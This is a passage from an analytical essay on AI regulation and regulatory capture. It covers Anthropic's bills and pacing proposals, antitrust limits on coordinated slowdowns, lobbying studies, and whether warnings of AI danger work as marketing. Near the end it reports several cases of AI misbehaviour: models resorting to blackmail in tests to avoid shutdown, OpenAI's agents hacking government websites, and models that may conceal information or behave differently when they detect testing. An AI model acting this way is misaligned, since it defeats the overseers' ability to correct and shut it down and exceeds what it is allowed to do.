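Amodei made much the same argument in August, when Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The laws Anthropic has supported mostly fit that description. Anthropic may support laws with thresholds because those are the ones that have a chance of passing, but that motive wouldn't change which firms the laws burden.

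### How an exemption can fail

Ball's warning that the thresholds will eventually catch smaller firms applies more to the computing threshold than to the revenue threshold. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, but a company with $500 million in revenue is already large.

A deliberate change to the thresholds would matter more. Anthropic's June framework, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, calls for reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually basing them on capability instead of computing power, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power in future. This makes sense on safety grounds, and Newsom's veto message made a similar argument. But a startup that found a way to build a very capable model with little computing power would then face the full set of duties. A stronger argument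 that small models can be dangerous makes it harder to exempt the firms that make them, so critics are right not to treat today's thresholds as permanent.

Rules can also restrict open-weight models indirectly. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing" in July but stopped short of supporting a blanket ban on open weights. Three days earlier, Huang had published a letter defending open weights, which Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed. Amodei went further in November, when his second essay set out five principles. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), one of them is that regulators should be able to block a model that doesn't meet safety and security standards appropriate to its capabilities. If those standards required developers to keep a model's parameters secret, nobody could publish the weights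 and still comply, even if the law never mentioned open weights.

Customers who now run such models for free would have to pay someone, and Anthropic and OpenAI would be obvious candidates. The security standards are therefore important in judging whether Amodei's principles protect incumbents. If they restrict open weights only at capabilities that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the loss of competition may be worth accepting. If regulators also restrict much less capable models, the capture claim becomes much more convincing.

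### What preemption is worth

A large company can also gain from a federal law without harming any competitor, because preempting state laws may save it more than the new duties cost. In a hypothetical case, the federal duties cost a company $30 million a year, and complying with several similar state laws would have cost $10 million. There is also a 5% chance each year that some state passes a much stricter law that would cost the company $1 billion. Avoiding that risk is worth $50 million a year on average, so preemption is worth $60 million a year, twice what the duties cost. Real companies do have reason to fear a stricter law more than a handful of similar ones.

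Tech groups usually argue for preemption by saying that small firms can't keep track of fifty sets of rules, which is a good argument when the state laws apply to small firms. According to Business Today, Anthropic's draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. In the frontier laws, the heaviest of these duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so those companies would get most of the savings.

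OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that Congress could displace state laws at once, while the federal duties would take years to set up, leaving no binding rules in the meantime. The institute adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, would develop the missing tests with the firms it was supposed to measure.

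Anthropic's position on preemption has shifted. In June it urged Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). In October its own draft overrode several kinds of state rule. The two positions are consistent if the draft counts as a rigorous law, though Bullock's comparison gives some reason to doubt that it does. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum, that states should remain free to go further in many areas, and that companies should be liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow every rule. If Anthropic holds to that, it gives up much of what made preemption valuable, as well as the kind of legal shield SB 813 first offered.

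By then, Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). They have mostly resisted preemption, so a bill that depended on it would have had worse prospects than in October. The November position may still be sincere, but the wording of the next draft bill will be better evidence of that than the essay.

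### Amodei's three steps

The September essay went further than any of these bills because it asked companies to limit how fast they improve their models. Amodei called his first step "embedded evaluators". Each frontier company would give outside experts, such as the testing organisation METR, roughly the same access as employees. The experts would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step and asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

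In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the companies might agree on checkpoints. For example, a model able to break into computers on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before anyone developed it further. The companies might also limit the computing power used for training, or the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

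The third step is to try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Critics immediately suspected that the first step would raise rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a burden Anthropic takes on voluntarily becomes an advantage only if the state imposes it on competitors. This slightly overstates the case, since customers might pay more for a supplier that outsiders inspect, but Anthropic would still prefer its main competitors to bear the same cost.

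The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or 40% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.4% for one with $50 billion. A smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators, but if the law required anything close to that level of inspection, the $500 million threshold would be much too low.

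### Would an agreed slowdown be a cartel?

Under Amodei's second step, companies could sell as much as they liked but would improve their products more slowly, and they would profit by spending less. In an ordinary cartel, competitors profit by agreeing to sell less so that the price goes up. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mostly to stop the other from taking their customers. If both cut this to $12 billion, each saves $8 billion and neither gains on the other, but customers wait longer for better models. Anthropic would keep the lead that Karpf complains about and spend less defending it.

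A cartel that agreed to slow down would also want to slow its challengers, so that none caught up in the meantime, but Amodei says he wants to leave them alone. In a post that The Code archived, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the very best models, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers", including those with open weights.

His November proposal is specific enough to test the cartel claim. It would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to help build the next one. A company that releases two such models a year could lose four to six months of progress annually, though probably less, since its researchers could do other work while they waited. A competitor half a year behind would not have to wait until it reached the frontier. The rule would therefore give competitors time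 to catch up, so it would work poorly as a cartel.

But Amodei also wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In July Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the frontier. If these controls held back the most likely challengers while the American leaders agreed to slow down, the leaders would run less risk of being overtaken. Together, the two policies look much more like a cartel than either does alone. The effect would depend largely on whether any American startup could raise enough money and get enough chips to catch up.

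Cartels also tend to collapse because each member gains by cheating, and so do safety agreements. The New Indian Express describes a formal model of an AI race in which one outcome is that the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. The newspaper adds that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to solve this problem. They would make it possible to trust a safety agreement, but they would also catch members that cheat, which every cartel needs somebody to do.

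It therefore matters who sets the limits, because companies that negotiate them privately will be tempted to choose a speed that suits their profits. Amodei himself wrote that the most effective approach is "via regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies". A regulator could set limits that the companies dislike, or lift them once the safety work is done.

### What antitrust law allows

The request for legal permission to cooperate predated the September essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) mentions that Anthropic had already asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination. It also quotes OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a careful rival comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it.

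The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could well automatically condemn a joint pause by AI labs too.

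A safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding among its members because price competition would lead to unsafe work. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

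A company can legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Companies can probably also do safety research together if each sets its own timetable. A middle option is for every company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell them when to stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend but still risky, because one company's failed test would halt another's work. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

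If Congress required companies to stop at certain capabilities, they would be obeying a law instead of conspiring, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Felstead prefers that solution but did not expect it soon. An antitrust exemption for private agreements is more worrying, because the companies would control the terms. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for one "a ruse", though the request could be sincere and still be a bad idea. Felstead, who wants laboratories to be able to cooperate on safety, also opposes a general exemption and would allow only a narrow mechanism with conditions against collusion.

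### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which the agency confirmed on 30 September, concerns consumer protection and is not an antitrust case over the pacing plan. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that officials are looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The agency opened the investigation over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, before Amodei published his essay. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasts it with a 2024 competition inquiry that examined partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

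In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. A source quoted in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said that the subpoenas covered documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and information about privacy policies, and that the agency also planned to question top executives. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation extends to METR, the organisation Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator. The FTC confirmed the investigation but did not say whether it had found any violation. Neither report suggests that it was examining whether the companies had agreed to slow down.

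## How companies and donors influence AI policy

Taking positions on bills is a small part of how companies influence policy. They can also hire lobbyists, meet officials privately, fund research and write standards that later become law. If AI leaders exaggerate danger to burden their competitors, we would expect some of this work to push for stricter rules, but most of what researchers and journalists have documented pushes for weaker ones.

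### What the lobbying records show

American companies must disclose their spending on federal lobbying each quarter. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that AI companies steadily increased their spending over the year but still spent far less than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic hired three more lobbying firms between December and late January. One mostly represents health-care clients, and Anthropic had just launched a health-care version of its model, Claude. OpenAI has its own lobbyists and has also used two of Washington's best-known firms.

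The companies that warn most loudly about catastrophe are therefore not the ones that spend most on lobbying, but spending totals don't show which companies have the most influence over AI rules. Each company reports a single figure for all its lobbying, so Amazon's, for example, covers tax and antitrust as well as AI. Anthropic may have hired its new health-care lobbyists more to help it sell to hospitals than to influence safety laws. The totals also leave out super PACs and gifts such as donations for President Trump's White House ballroom, which Axios suggests may achieve more than ordinary lobbying now that the White House makes most AI policy.

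Industry far outnumbers everyone else in counts of AI lobbyists and meetings with officials. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite a finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. But these counts group together companies that want opposite things, such as Nvidia and Anthropic.

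Companies also lobby through trade associations. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be used for many different tasks. A company can therefore support a rule in its own name while funding an association that fights it.

### What policy experts were afraid of

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staffers, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, mostly in the United States. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers defined capture much as Carpenter and Moss do. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

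| Channel | Interviews that named it | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that rules would lose the "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and salon dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that can't afford their own computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
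| Status | 7 | Officials who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Most of the experts' examples were arguments against regulation, such as the claims that it would hold back innovation or that open-source models drive economic growth. An AI ethics researcher said that companies keep attention on chatbots and image generators so that police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because officials lose those arguments, just as they would lose an argument with the military about its own statistics.

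Most of the experts feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Some also worried about rules that pursue one goal, such as innovation, at the expense of others. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products and so did not need protection from competitors. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it no longer holds for a company preparing to go public. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant because a single training run costs a billion dollars, which already keeps newcomers out. This argument holds up better today, although it doesn't cover a startup that learns to train a very capable model cheaply.

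The former staffer did describe something close to the capture claim, saying that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up. In Salop and Scheffman's model this is the best case for an incumbent, because its own costs stay the same and any rise in price is profit. Other experts thought that voluntary commitments set the agenda for regulation. One such commitment is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for adding safeguards as its models become more dangerous. California's SB 53 makes companies publish safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic already had, but it could raise costs for few rivals, because OpenAI and Google had published frameworks too and the law exempts smaller developers from this duty.

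The sample is too small to show how common any of these practices are, and the researchers chose it partly through people they knew. It also left out employees of the AI companies, including companies that say their competitors want to regulate them out of business. Still, hardly any of the experts said that AI companies were seeking strict rules to keep out competitors, though they had the opportunity to say so. Most also didn't think that industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues caution against saying that it has, and they question the sincerity of some people who do, including Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

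### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support AI regulation much less in private than in public. The best-documented case is OpenAI's lobbying over the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, which puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high risk". Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

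Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. In September OpenAI sent the officials a seven-page white paper, in which it argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It asked for exemptions in education and employment, for example when a model drafts exam questions for a teacher to check.

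OpenAI got most of what it wanted in the version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. That version left out an amendment OpenAI had opposed, as well as earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high risk. Developers of the most powerful models instead had a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. Lawmakers also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions, after OpenAI raised its concerns.

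This doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes. Google and Microsoft, which had much more experience in Brussels, had also lobbied for lighter duties on companies like themselves. The documents also don't quite show OpenAI publicly asking for rules at the same time as it privately fought them, because it wrote the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing requirement. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had requested its comments and that the Act had changed a great deal since then.

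Altman was fairly open about the conflict by 2023, however. In May, the month he testified to the Senate, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI wanted the licence but did not want GPT-3 or its image generator, DALL-E, in the high-risk class. A company could sincerely hold both positions, but they also fit critics' charge that talk of future danger is a distraction.

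The lobbying fits the strict capture claim less well. Google and Microsoft wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that use a general-purpose model for something risky, and OpenAI's argument supported the same approach. Many of those companies are smaller than the developers whose models they use. If a startup builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of GPT-3 and only the startup has to comply, OpenAI saves money at its own customer's expense. Every other developer of general-purpose models, including any newcomer, also saves money, so OpenAI gains no advantage over them. Shifting the expense to customers is a good reason to dislike the arrangement, but it has little to do with raising rivals' costs.

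Some of OpenAI's requests could have made its products safer. For example, it wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to finish a long assessment.

Small companies lobbied too. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, later worked with the French AI startup Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU AI Act. This is consistent with Stigler's view that small firms can have political influence.

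### Safety work as a reason not to regulate

OpenAI's white paper described the company's safeguards at length and called its approach "industry-leading". It appeared to suggest that these safeguards should be enough to keep OpenAI's systems out of the high-risk class. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, told Perrigo that the message amounted to "trust us to self-regulate".

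Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that technical safety work often also gives companies influence over how the law applies to them. Their examples include encryption, synthetic data (artificial data that resembles real data) and federated learning, which trains a model on information that stays on people's own devices. Companies present these techniques as ways to protect privacy or make AI fairer. But a company that never gathers its users' data in one place, for example, could argue that the duties of a data collector don't apply to it, although its model still learns from those users. Yew and Judge extend the argument to safety tests and alignment techniques.

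*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies a related idea, "avoision", to the EU's AI Act. Avoision means defeating the purpose of a law without breaking it. An American example might be a developer that stops training a model just short of 10²⁶ operations so that SB 53 doesn't cover it.

The safety techniques may work well. Encryption, for example, protects people's data even if the company's lawyers also mention it to a regulator. The problem arises when a company offers its safety work as a substitute for a legal duty rather than in addition to one. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it helped turn a voluntary practice into an obligation, which is close to the opposite of what Yew and Judge describe. Its October draft bill fits their description better, because it would have replaced several kinds of state rules with tests and evaluations that the company already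 favoured.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, sees a similar pattern in 2024. In its account, the companies first persuaded the US government to let industry's expertise guide regulation, and then much of the industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might", although the bill covered only a narrow class of models. The institute is right that a company's cooperation with a government laboratory is weak evidence of how it will react to a binding law. But it overstates the industry's unity, given the positions Musk and Anthropic took.

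### Counting influence in news reports

In June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues published *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They also recorded the arguments that people in the articles used to justify such behaviour. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. People also frequently cited the national interest and competitiveness.

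All 11 recurring arguments identified in the study favour less regulation, or at least later or voluntary regulation. The argument that AI is so dangerous that the government must regulate it is not among them. Many of the articles covered the international AI summits of 2023 to 2025, the first of which was about catastrophic risk, so that argument should have appeared if frightening officials into passing strict rules were one of the industry's main tactics.

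This is only moderate evidence, because the researchers weren't really looking for that tactic. Their list includes playing down risks but not overstating them. The nearest entry is hype, which they define as promoting what AI can do without evidence. Researchers who recorded only arguments against regulation would find few calls for more of it.

The choice of articles also strongly affected the numbers. Twenty-five came from a collection of seemingly relevant articles that the researchers and their colleagues had gathered. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Google News, from which the researchers kept only Reuters stories because an earlier study had rated Reuters the most reliable source. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Reuters reporters can't describe private meetings they never hear about, so the 3% figure reflects what gets into the news more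 than how much companies lobby.

Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had nothing in common on the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped anything they couldn't agree on. This method is legitimate, and the researchers were open about the disagreements, but the total of 249 depends heavily on those discussions. Another pair of readers might well have reached a different number.

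A larger problem is how broadly the study defines capture. Outside the broad category of public argument, the most frequent mechanisms were disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, such as those on copyright or privacy. A company that breaks copyright law may deserve a large fine, but it hasn't captured anyone unless it also influences the people who make or enforce the law. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms affect regulation, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. There may be good reasons to do so, but finding 249 instances in 100 articles isn't one of them.

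### Who sends evidence to regulators

A federal agency usually has to invite and consider written comments from the public before making a rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-funded companies can gain an advantage in this process by submitting more technical information than anyone else, which she calls information capture. AI companies seem well placed to do this because they know more about their models than the government does.

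In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments about AI from people and organisations to ten federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a comment of the same length from a university or civil society organisation cited about nine. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited more sources than individual businesses, especially laws and court cases, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to them.

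The researchers found little sign that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. This is probably right, but a comment can contain a lot of technical information without citing anything, and the researchers could not measure whether the citations influenced any rule. Comments may not matter much anyway. In a study of 854 federal rules that the researchers mention, about two thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies that can meet with agency officials also have less need to submit well-sourced comments.

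Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who give regulators a wider choice of policies, because these groups cite many sources of every kind. That description is generous, since an advocate can cite many sources for a single policy and the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported. They also found that just 38 organisations accounted for over half of all self-citations. Thirteen of these were civil society organisations, more than any other type.

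### Who pays the safety side

The influence of people who warn about AI deserves the same scrutiny. Wei and colleagues studied only companies, though they acknowledge that other interest groups can affect policy. One of their interviewees said that some government jobs exist only because an outside party pays for them. The researchers also cite a Politico report that Google and Microsoft were funding congressional staffers who worked on AI.

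Philanthropists who worry about catastrophe have used the same method. The largest such donor is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded AI research at the think tank RAND, journalism fellowships at the Tarbell Center, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later joined the company. Horizon and Tarbell say that their donors have no control over what fellows advise or write.

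Such assurances are hard for outsiders to check, and they don't fully answer the concern, because a donor who never gives an instruction still decides which organisations can afford to hire. Wei and colleagues describe the same effect in universities, where a company can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their mind. If Google's support for such people counts as influence, so does a foundation's.

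Under Carpenter and Moss's test, showing that this influence amounts to capture would require evidence that policy moved towards what Anthropic or its investors wanted. The frontier laws in California and New York put their heaviest duties on Anthropic and a few similar companies, so they seem an unlikely way for an investor to make Anthropic more profitable. A more reasonable worry is that a congressional office with only one AI expert may hear a great deal about extinction and very little about, say, automated decisions on welfare benefits. That could happen even if every donor were sincere and owned no shares in AI companies.

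The research on capture also depends on donors. The study by Wei and colleagues was a RAND project funded by gifts from RAND supporters, whom the paper doesn't name. The laboratory behind the study of news articles has grants from the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, Luminate and others. Both studies' results are roughly what a donor who favours regulation might hope for. That doesn't justify dismissing them, and the researchers published enough about their methods for others to find the weaknesses. But philanthropic money shouldn't be treated as neutral merely because it doesn't come from a technology company.

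Researchers who refuse company money have few other sources of funding. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and more technical experts in government, which would make officials less dependent on companies and foundations. People who want very strict rules may not like the result, since the former congressional staffer told Wei's team that offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation.

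## Whether warnings of danger help sell AI

Unlike lobbying, a warning about AI can help a company even if officials ignore it, because it can also reach investors and customers. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) jokes that "if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". The reasoning is that a technology able to kill everyone must be very powerful, so it should earn a great deal of money. By this logic, investors will pay more for a share of the company that owns it, and customers will be more eager to try it.

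Danger is a sign of commercial value only when both come from the same ability. Nerve gas, for example, could kill a city's population, but an office has no use for it. Warnings of danger also attract investors only if they expect the company to collect its profits before a catastrophe or a regulator stops it.

A warning of danger can raise or lower an AI company's value, and only evidence can show which effect a particular warning had. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to earn a company a fortune, F, and that otherwise the company will earn nothing. She values the company at 0.10F. After reading a frightening essay, she raises that chance to 15% but also comes to believe that AI this powerful would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. She now values the company at 0.15 × 0.9 × F, or 0.135F, which is 35% more than before. But if she also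 expects frightened governments to take 30% of the profits, her valuation falls to about 0.095F, slightly less than it was before she read the essay.

### Where the argument came from

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in the post *You're Doing It Wrong*. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a journalist who writes that AI will soon enslave us has accepted the industry's account of how capable AI is and passed it on to more readers. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* describes a podcast with Vinsel as a guest, in which the hosts admitted that their own publication was fond of this kind of writing.

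Executives who issue the warnings themselves are a somewhat different case, since they know more than the journalist does and have something to sell. Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, still applies Vinsel's word to them. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he thinks their warnings present their own work as being as important as work can be and deserving of unprecedented investment.

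The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes the version of the argument most focused on fundraising. It calls *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's risks, "a pitch deck too", meaning the slides a startup shows to investors. In this reading, each of the essay's themes is also aimed at investors. The claim that no technology has ever mattered more attracts capital, and the claim that China is catching up makes the next funding round feel patriotic.

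### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave these critics their best example on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not release to the public. It cited the model's "large increase in capabilities", as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Anthropic said Mythos could find flaws in many programs, browsers and operating systems, including zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A criminal with the model might use such flaws to shut down or take control of computers. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, and started Project Glasswing, a partnership with technology firms to secure important software before Mythos became more widely available.

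The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* calls Anthropic's evidence "unsettling" but points out that the company published it with a slick video while preparing to sell shares. If this was a marketing tactic, it was a familiar one. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early ancestor of ChatGPT, because it considered the model too dangerous. When OpenAI later released it, the only result was greater curiosity about what the company was building. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes the critic Brian Phillips, who had recognised "too dangerous to release" as an old industry tactic.

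Other critics objected to the lack of proof. Emily Bender told the BBC, for the article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, that such announcements were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The restricted release made this complaint harder to answer because most outside researchers couldn't try the model.

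Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to that too, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*. OpenAI may have copied a successful piece of marketing, or it may have discovered the same danger.

OpenAI's excessive caution about GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, is weak evidence about Mythos, which came seven years later and finds security flaws. By September there was also evidence from outside the companies that AI agents could break into real systems. Transluce, an independent laboratory that tests models, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times. The discovery doesn't confirm Anthropic's claims about Mythos, since the agents were OpenAI's, but it does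 make it hard to argue that companies made up the hacking ability of advanced models as marketing.

Withholding a model reduces sales, at least for a while. But Anthropic also gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to Mythos, which let them judge for themselves whether it was worth paying for. If the model worked as described, that access would have promoted it at least as well as any advertisement.

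### Which warnings flatter the product

A warning can be true and still be good publicity, because the dangerous ability is often the one customers want. A program that finds unknown security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, says that a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could usually help make vaccines too.

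Other warnings are much less flattering. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. Few customers want an assistant that does this, even if it takes skill. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison fits blackmail much better than zero-days, because the ability to find zero-days has legitimate uses and a truck's tendency to catch fire has none.

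Investors may see the same difference. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research was less concerned about the threat to humanity than about what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. He said ordinary investors had every reason to question the company's path.

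Admitting a fault can still win trust. The Straits Times mentions studies going back to the 1940s which found that acknowledging an argument's weaknesses makes it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. This is a plausible reason for disclosing the blackmail tests, but the studies concerned persuasion in general and don't show that such disclosures increase sales of AI.

Companies can also make a true story more frightening by leaving things out. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces a popular story about GPT-4's behaviour to the model's system card, a document in which OpenAI described its training, failures and safety problems. OpenAI's version left out the testers' prompts and interventions, so the model seemed to have acted more independently than it had. The article suggests that companies volunteer such stories because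 the stories are "the best advertising money can't buy". California's SB 53 now requires companies to publish a basic report with each new frontier model, but they still have plenty of freedom in how they tell the story.

Amodei answered the charge of overhyping by telling CBS News in 2025 that people could already check some of his claims, while others would "depend on the future". The advertising argument is easiest to test on claims that can already be checked. If a model can't find the flaws its maker says it can, customers will notice, but they can't check a prediction of extinction in the same way.

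### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. This was three months before Coxon resigned and Amodei published his call to slow down. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) described a version from late September, in which Anthropic spent about 80 of 261 pages on risks and 48 on its business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had spent only about 38 pages on its risks. In the version Anthropic made public on 26 October, risks took up 93 of 335 pages.

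Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that models might resist shutdown or conceal information, and that a model's safety is harder to judge when the model detects that it is being tested. Reuters thought few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

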